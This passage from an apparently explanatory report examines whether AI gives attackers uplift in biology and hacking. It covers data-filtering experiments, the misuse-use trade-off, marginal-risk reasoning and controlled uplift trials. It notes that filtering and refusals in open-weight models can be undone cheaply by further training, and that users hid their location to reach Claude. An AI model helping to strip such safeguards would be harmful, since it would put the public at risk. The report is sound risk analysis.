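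The scientists also hid their location, but this is weak evidence of malice. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their regions, so even a cancer researcher there would have to hide their location to use it. The vague progress reports are harder to explain, though the scientists may just have been keeping unpublished research secret.

Even knowing a scientist's intent might not show whether their work is dangerous. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a researcher could answer every question about their purpose honestly and still be helping to build a weapon. People who are open about their malicious intent, on the other hand, are often amateurs.

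Without evidence of intent, these cases do not meet the definition of malicious use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) rightly calls them "potential instances" of work that could support weapons. They are also unrepresentative, since Anthropic selected them as notable. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

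The cases contain some evidence that greater capability makes models more useful for sensitive research. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. For the smallpox-related grant application, the much newer Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different and a good grant application doesn't show that the experiment would succeed. Controlled studies of how much AI helps novices and experts are better evidence.

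### Removing harmful material from training

If the harmful part of a capability depends on particular training material, developers could leave that material out and still improve everything else. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with hacking before it released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot expanded the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever succeeds when a model attempts a task. Moonshot removed both the text and the security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

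Moonshot, which says it removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, tested the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model failed twice as often as the version trained without the removal, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%, but a tool that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker.

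Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This slightly overstates the case, because Moonshot's training included security tasks. Most of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed those tasks, which is better evidence for the second premise. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the program does, and ordinary coding teaches that too. Moonshot may also have missed some security material, in which case a more thorough removal would work better.

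On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from about 56% for K3 to 61% for K3.1 Pro, while the hacking score more than doubled. The two scales are not comparable, but the coding score would have been a poor guide to the change in hacking ability.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a modest aim. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, fewer than Kimi solved before Moonshot curbed its hacking ability and more than it solved afterward.

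Filtering training data looks more promising in biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge concerns particular organisms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the removal of documents about biological threats from language models' training data, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

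To study what happens as models grow, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, each model ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein. The researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

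From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For the filtered models, which had seen no proteins labelled as viral, it rose by 0.071. That is 36% as much, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore reduced how much the targeted ability grew with model size but did not stop its growth, and it barely affected growth on non-viral proteins.

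The effect was also uneven. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the family that includes influenza showed almost no loss. A filter that works well on average may therefore fail for the viruses that worry people most.

In Pappas's article, Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND asks whether a model would need data on flu viruses to re-create a historical pandemic strain, or could extrapolate from other viral genomes. Maiwald and colleagues found that some ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins transfers from non-viral proteins. This answers only a small part of Berke's question, because predicting the effect of a mutation is much easier than designing a virus.

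Filtering can be undone once a model's weights are public. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training the filtered models further on the missing proteins, which cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures apply only to someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which would exclude many people but not a competent laboratory. Filtering is still much harder to undo than training that teaches a finished model to refuse requests.

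Developers can also copy general ability from one model to another by training the second on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic found in its own research that models distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. If so, better reasoning makes a model more dangerous even when it learns no new dangerous facts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging rivals from copying Claude, and it gave no figures for this finding, but the result fits what happened with Kimi.

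The second premise is therefore well supported for hacking, which mostly requires ordinary programming skill. General progress carries over only partly to biology, and developers can slow that transfer by withholding data.

### The trade-off between misuse and use

Almost any restriction that prevents harmful uses of AI also prevents some good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a formula for judging whether a restriction is worthwhile. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

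$$\text{Trade-off} = \underbrace{\frac{M}{U}\cdot\frac{h}{b}}_{\text{value ratio}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{e_M}{e_U}}_{\text{targetedness ratio}}$$

Here $M$ and $U$ are the numbers of misuses and legitimate uses, $h$ is the average harm of a misuse, and $b$ is the average benefit of a use. The restriction catches a share $t$ of the misuses and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the legitimate uses. It reduces the harm of the misuses it catches by a fraction $e_M$ and the benefit of the uses it catches by a fraction $e_U$. Multiplied out, the top of the formula is the harm prevented and the bottom is the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it. (In their text, Anderljung and Hazell define the targetedness ratio the other way up, but their equation is the version that makes sense.)

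Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is a misuse and that each misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. If a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate requests, and blocking a request prevents all of its harm or good, the targetedness ratio is 90. The product of the two ratios is 9, so the filter is clearly worthwhile. If attackers disguise their requests so well that the filter catches only 20% of them while blocking 10% of legitimate ones, the targetedness ratio falls to 2 and the product to 0.2, so the filter does more harm than good.

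Anthropic's filter let through most of the venom and toxin research by design, because Anthropic could not reliably tell whether the work would lead to a painkiller or a poison. The company concluded that a content filter cannot both allow the beneficial uses and prevent the harmful ones, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

DeepNude, by contrast, has such a high value ratio that a complete ban loses almost nothing, so a restriction does not need to be targeted.

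Removing training data weakens a model for legitimate and malicious users alike. Moonshot's removal made Kimi worse at exploiting flaws, which affects both criminals and the security staff who test their own companies' systems. Filtering viral proteins doesn't affect biologists who work on other things, but vaccine developers lose as much as a weapon-maker would. The weapon-maker may also have more reason to pay to restore the missing knowledge.

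Anderljung and Hazell recognise that restrictions on capability tend to be blunt, and generally prefer to limit the harm afterwards or punish the offender. They make an exception when those later measures are too weak, when the possible harm is very large, or when someone finds a well-targeted restriction. A pandemic plausibly meets the first two conditions. But the formula cannot settle disagreements about this case, because a pandemic's harm is so large and its probability so uncertain that reasonable people could put the value ratio far above or far below 1.

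More targeted restrictions would make that disagreement less important. Doni Bloomfield, a Fordham University law professor who specialises in biosecurity, and his colleagues propose restricting only the data that would teach a model to make viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and medical treatment. Pappas compares the idea to the rules that confine work on Ebola to high-security laboratories. The plan would not affect most biologists, and vaccine developers who need the data could apply for access.

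## Uplift and marginal risk

The third premise of the argument is that AI gives malicious actors uplift, meaning that they achieve more with it than they would have without it. This difference is counterfactual, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If a fraudster writes a convincing email with a chatbot, the email by itself is no evidence of uplift, since the fraudster might have written one just as good without the chatbot.

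Researchers can estimate how much a model helps by setting two similar groups the same task and giving the model to only one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, do this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They define uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, compared with using public tools alone. They call it generative uplift when the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift when it helps someone improve an existing plan. To measure revisionist uplift, they had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so part of any improvement could come from having a second day.

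An unfair comparison can make AI look more useful than it is. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) discusses a machine-learning method that produced a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional method of biological engineering. The machine-learning method took more than 12 months to develop, and its developers did not test what the traditional method could have achieved with more rounds.

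### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools, including earlier models, allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a risk assessment method around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* because they thought the debate about open-weight models had neglected it. An open model adds no marginal risk by repeating facts about a pathogen that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

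Uplift is how much a model adds to what a particular actor can do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to society, which also depends on defences and on how many people use the model. A chatbot may help a scammer write better emails, but the added risk is small if spam filters catch them just as often. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if it is cheaper to run or harder to monitor.

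Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the added risk from open models. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete study might still be correct.

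They applied the method to sexual images made without the subject's consent and found considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and people with no editing skill could then use the adapted model.

An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within a year or two. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, and defenders had similar tools. They also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption is much less safe now that open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have become good at exploiting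 flaws.

### Speed, scale and new abilities

AI can help an attacker work faster, attack more targets, or do something they could not do before. Biological engineering usually takes repeated rounds of designing, building and testing, and a model that proposes better designs could reduce the number of rounds. A patient, well-funded attacker might have reached the same result without it. Automated phishing mainly increases the scale of attacks, since a skilled criminal could already write each message.

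New abilities are the most worrying kind of uplift and the hardest to demonstrate. Walsh recommends assuming, until someone proves otherwise, that traditional engineering could eventually produce the same biological designs as AI. But for an attacker with little money or patience, a large enough gain in speed is effectively a new ability. Trials with a time limit cannot distinguish a new ability from a gain in speed, because participants without AI who fail to finish in five hours might have finished in five weeks.

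The size of the uplift also depends on who receives it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory today and the share who could do so in a hypothetical future where AI coaches them.

| Group | Approximate number | Today | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
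| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

The PhDs gain the most in percentage points, but their chances only double, while the science graduates' chances rise elevenfold. Because there are so many graduates, their smaller percentage-point gain would add about 2 million capable people, compared with 30,000 PhDs. These figures are judgements about a scenario rather than measurements, and making a virus is only one part of an attack.

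### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which have to succeed. If the chances of success at the $N$ steps are $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N$$

The table below applies this to an abstract attack with four steps. All the figures are invented.

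| Situation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| AI helps with step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| AI helps with steps 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| The same help, but step 4 is nearly impossible | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.000024 |

Making one step eight times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack eight times as likely to succeed, however hard the other steps are. But the attack can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Even if AI made the first three steps certain to succeed, the attack's chance of success could not exceed that of step 4, whether that remained 10% or 1 in 10,000.

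In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an actor's chance of succeeding at each step of an attack rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power (skill and resources). A few actors have a great deal of power and most have very little. The model's main result is that if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably responsible, although weak actors are far more numerous. If an attack takes fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

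An AI system that performs one step of an attack for its user could shift the danger towards novices, even if every other step stays as hard as before. As a simplified example, suppose that an expert has a 90% chance of completing each step and a novice 30%, and that there are 100 novices for every expert, all equally willing to attack. Experts then account for about 71% of the successes in a five-step attack. If an AI system performs one of those steps, leaving four, novices account for 55%.

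Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in developing a dangerous new organism is finding out how it spreads, and that AI does not make this easier. Spread depends mostly on the environment, so the organism's makers would have to test it under realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive. More intelligence cannot replace data that nobody has collected. Montague estimates, from theory rather than measurement, that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. The argument applies only to new organisms. Montague considers known pathogens a lesser threat because doctors understand them and may have vaccines, but an attacker would not need to find out whether they spread.

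#### What the chain assumes

Each chance in the chain is conditional on success at the earlier steps, so the figure for step 3 is the chance that someone who has completed steps 1 and 2 will also complete step 3. Testing each step on a fresh group of people doesn't measure this, because the group can include people who would have failed an earlier step. Suppose half the actors have a 90% chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, which suggests that 25% will complete both, but the correct figure is 41% because most of those who pass the first step are skilled. AI could cause the opposite error, an overestimate, if it helps unskilled people pass the first step and they then fail the second.

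The chain also describes a single route. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk along that route only, and that claims about overall risk require checking the alternatives. An attacker who cannot complete one step may find a plan that doesn't require it, and a model could help with the search.

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, just as it does with the number of attackers. Over 100 attempts, a chance of 0.001 per attempt becomes about 10%, and a chance of 0.024 becomes about 91%. An attacker may also be able to repeat a single step. If each try at a step has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 65%. Repetition matters most for hacking, where another try may take a few seconds of computing. In a laboratory, each failure uses up time and materials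 and gives the authorities another opportunity to notice. Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of repetition when failures share a cause, since someone who lacks a necessary skill will probably fail the same way again.

#### Chains with real data

In a 2024 OpenAI study, 100 people planned the five stages of a biological attack, half with the internet alone and half with a chatbot as well. Experts scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Walsh treated the scores as chances of success, multiplied them across the stages, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. This gave an expected toll of 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

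The OpenAI study found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so chance could explain much of this gap. Treating the scores as probabilities is also doubtful, because a plan that scores 5 out of 10 may have no chance of working. The calculation is more useful for showing how modest gains compound. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps by 28% makes the whole attack about 3.4 times as likely to succeed.

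Righetti built a fuller chain of estimates, from the number of capable people to the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group at 0.15% today (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario but the risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that less qualified people are less likely to try. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% today and 0.6% with AI.

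### Choosing the baseline

A trial can estimate how much help AI gives in total by comparing a new model with the internet alone, or estimate only what the new release adds by comparing it with last year's model. A developer could truthfully report a large effect from the first comparison and none from the second. Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the baseline and the threshold for material uplift before a trial starts, so that a developer can't later choose whichever comparison looks best. "The internet alone" also needs a definition, because search engines now put AI-generated answers above their results.

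Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used another model as its baseline. Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company recruited people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree, and gave Beam to ten of them and Moonshot's Kimi K3 to another ten. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model for help. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did laboratory work.

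Beam users scored 0.4 on average, and Kimi K3 users scored 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection described this as slight evidence that Beam was safer and concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

The trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly. People who score zero with a model cannot have gained much from it on that scale, so the missing comparison is a smaller problem than the sample size. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and for a rare, severe attack the occasional success matters more than the median.

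Refusals may also explain part of the gap. Beam refused 64.6% of a separate set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so an advantage that came from refusals might not last.

Reflection's other tests show how much the baseline matters. Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. That was the highest score among 13 open-weight models, but four others were within about a percentage point, so Beam added almost nothing compared with them. All 13 models beat the human expert reference score of 31%.

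### How small steps add up

Reflection rates a model's risk as "Limited" if, relative to comparable open-weight models, the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand threats. Once Beam is public, it will be among the models that developers can compare the next release with.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers count an increase in an attacker's chance of success as material only if it exceeds 25%, and that each new model raises the chance by 20% relative to the previous one. Each increase would fall below the threshold, but the chance would be 6.2 times its starting level after ten releases and 38 times after twenty. A trial with ten people in each group would be very unlikely to detect any one of these increases.

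There is still a good case for the marginal comparison, because it measures what a decision about one model can change. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. An absolute standard might even block a model for providing information that is available in a library. But the comparison has to include cost. Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class, which could let an attacker do more with the same budget even if Beam provides no more knowledge than those models.

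The marginal-risk argument is weaker when many developers use it at once, since each can cite the others' models to claim that its own adds nothing. A government setting a rule for all open-weight models can affect all their future releases, so its baseline should be a world without those releases. Developers can keep the marginal comparison and still detect slow growth in uplift by including in every trial a group that uses no AI, or one that uses the same old model each time.

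## Evidence from biology experiments

Biology is the field where people most fear that AI will help attackers, because a pathogen can keep spreading after an attack. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they ask them to write attack plans for experts to grade, answer difficult questions about virology, or do laboratory work with harmless materials. So far AI has helped a great deal with the questions and much less with the laboratory work, and researchers disagree about why.

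### Attack plans on paper

In one of the first controlled experiments, published in January 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, as Gupta and colleagues summarise it. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. With 15 teams, however, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The models it tested also dated from summer 2023.

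OpenAI published its study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students in the same month. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) describes the result as "mild uplift".

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study at Amazon, using an unreleased model and 527 people with limited scientific training, 139 of whom worked on plans for biological attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Uplift counted as material only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least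 uplift of the four weapon types.

This rule is strict because an improvement in only one of the two comparisons would not count. The experts also judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% of the biology plans written with its help. Even so, the graders' average estimates of the chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties were as low as 2.6%. These estimates are guesses, because nobody carried out the plans.

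### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 researchers led by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker has to select all the true ones and no others. Experts averaged about 22% when allowed to consult anything except language models and colleagues.

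That score looks worse than it is, because someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get all five statements in a question right only about 22% of the time ($0.74^5 \approx 0.22$). But the models were scored the same way, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

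A model's score does not show that a novice could get the same answers from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. In the AI condition, they could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers. Otherwise, they had the internet with AI features turned off.

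Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as many correct answers. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is large even at the lower end.

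On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

Much of this evidence comes from just ten participants, none with a scientific background, who answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did longer computing tasks, usually only one each.

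AI did not help on one of the long tasks, a virus design exercise, where participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, and a determined person could partly replace that help with time or a good library. The evidence is weak, however, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

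The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, almost twice as much as the novices who could consult it. Novices therefore got much less from the models than they could have, because they doubted correct answers or asked poor questions. They would often have scored higher by copying the model's answers, but copying is not possible when the work involves handling living cells.

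### Trials in the laboratory

OpenAI said it moved beyond written tests in 2024 because knowing that an experiment requires a certain measurement, or even writing down the steps, is much easier than carrying it out on real samples. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government laboratory, therefore planned a hands-on laboratory study.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

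If AI had made no difference, chance would have given the AI group a lead at least this large about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the difference between the groups. The report says that one more person without AI succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but it gives the total as three.

The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice can fail. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, but it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

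#### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial in summer 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

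Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Hong and colleagues considered three of them the core of the process and, before the trial began, chose completion of all three as their main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

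| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row describes nine people, four with AI and five without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

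The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned because so few participants completed the core tasks. They chose the sample size on the assumption that about 19% would do so without AI and 40% with it. At the low completion rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a moderate one.

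The intermediate results suggest a modest benefit from AI. Participants with AI did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it was one of many comparisons and came from a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for AI.

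Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody could complete a later step without the earlier ones, so a group that starts with a lead will tend to keep it. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

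After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. It is well below the gain Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks with models from the same period.

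#### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
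| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But superforecasters expected AI to double the chance of success, while virologists expected it to make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the estimate from the combined tasks. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be luck.

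The surprise mattered because people had been using test scores to judge the danger. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, writes that developers could once help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so a high score is now little evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

#### How realistic the trial was

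The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. A novice who completed all three core tasks would still be a long way from making a dangerous virus.

Other features of the study made the task harder. Participants could not study at home, take a course or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while an attacker might have a year. Many participants were also unskilled at using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never showed a model a picture of their work. But people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed much.

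### Does tacit knowledge protect us?

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Many sceptics about AI and biological weapons argue that a model can provide instructions but not this skill, so laboratory work will remain a barrier even as models improve. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefence scholar who doubted the importance of the list of toxic molecules, made the case for tacit knowledge in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, years before chatbots became useful.

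Some results from the Active Site trial fit this argument. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. The participants with AI also came to see it as less useful as the weeks passed. But if novices can learn manual skills from free videos, those skills are less of a barrier than the word "tacit" suggests.

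Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply for SecureBio that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a full procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented problem takes years of experience. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to causing harm require only the basic skills.

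They have good evidence that basic skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, compete each year to engineer organisms. The trial also supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of novices managed it without AI or a teacher.

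It is less clear that basic skills are enough. The students in these examples had teachers, and someone else had usually checked that their projects could work. Most participants in the trial failed the later tasks. Whether a harmful project would need expert judgement depends on the project, and researchers have good reason not to publish a detailed answer. The disagreement is therefore about which missing skills stopped the novices in the trial, and their records contain some evidence on that.

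### Wrong advice from the 2025 models

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of those records. They examined the DNA assembly task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model.

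Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people in the AI group had, in their last attempt, used a combination of components and a method that could work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in that group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several components, both right and wrong. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task, which had made the hands-on work seem like the main obstacle.

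Of the 77 people in the AI group, 17 never requested materials, 31 tried an approach that could not have worked, 17 tried a workable approach but failed, and 12 succeeded. Planning errors stopped more people than failures in hands-on work did. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice, especially when questions were poorly written. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

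Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper estimate of success at the hands-on stage, since the people who chose wrongly might have failed there too. That seems likely, because someone careful enough to notice bad advice is probably also more careful in the laboratory.

The new analysis weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation of this one task but does not refute it. More than half of the participants failed even with a workable approach. Bad advice explains why AI failed to make the task easier, but not why the task was hard, because people without AI did about equally badly.

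#### What a repeat trial might find

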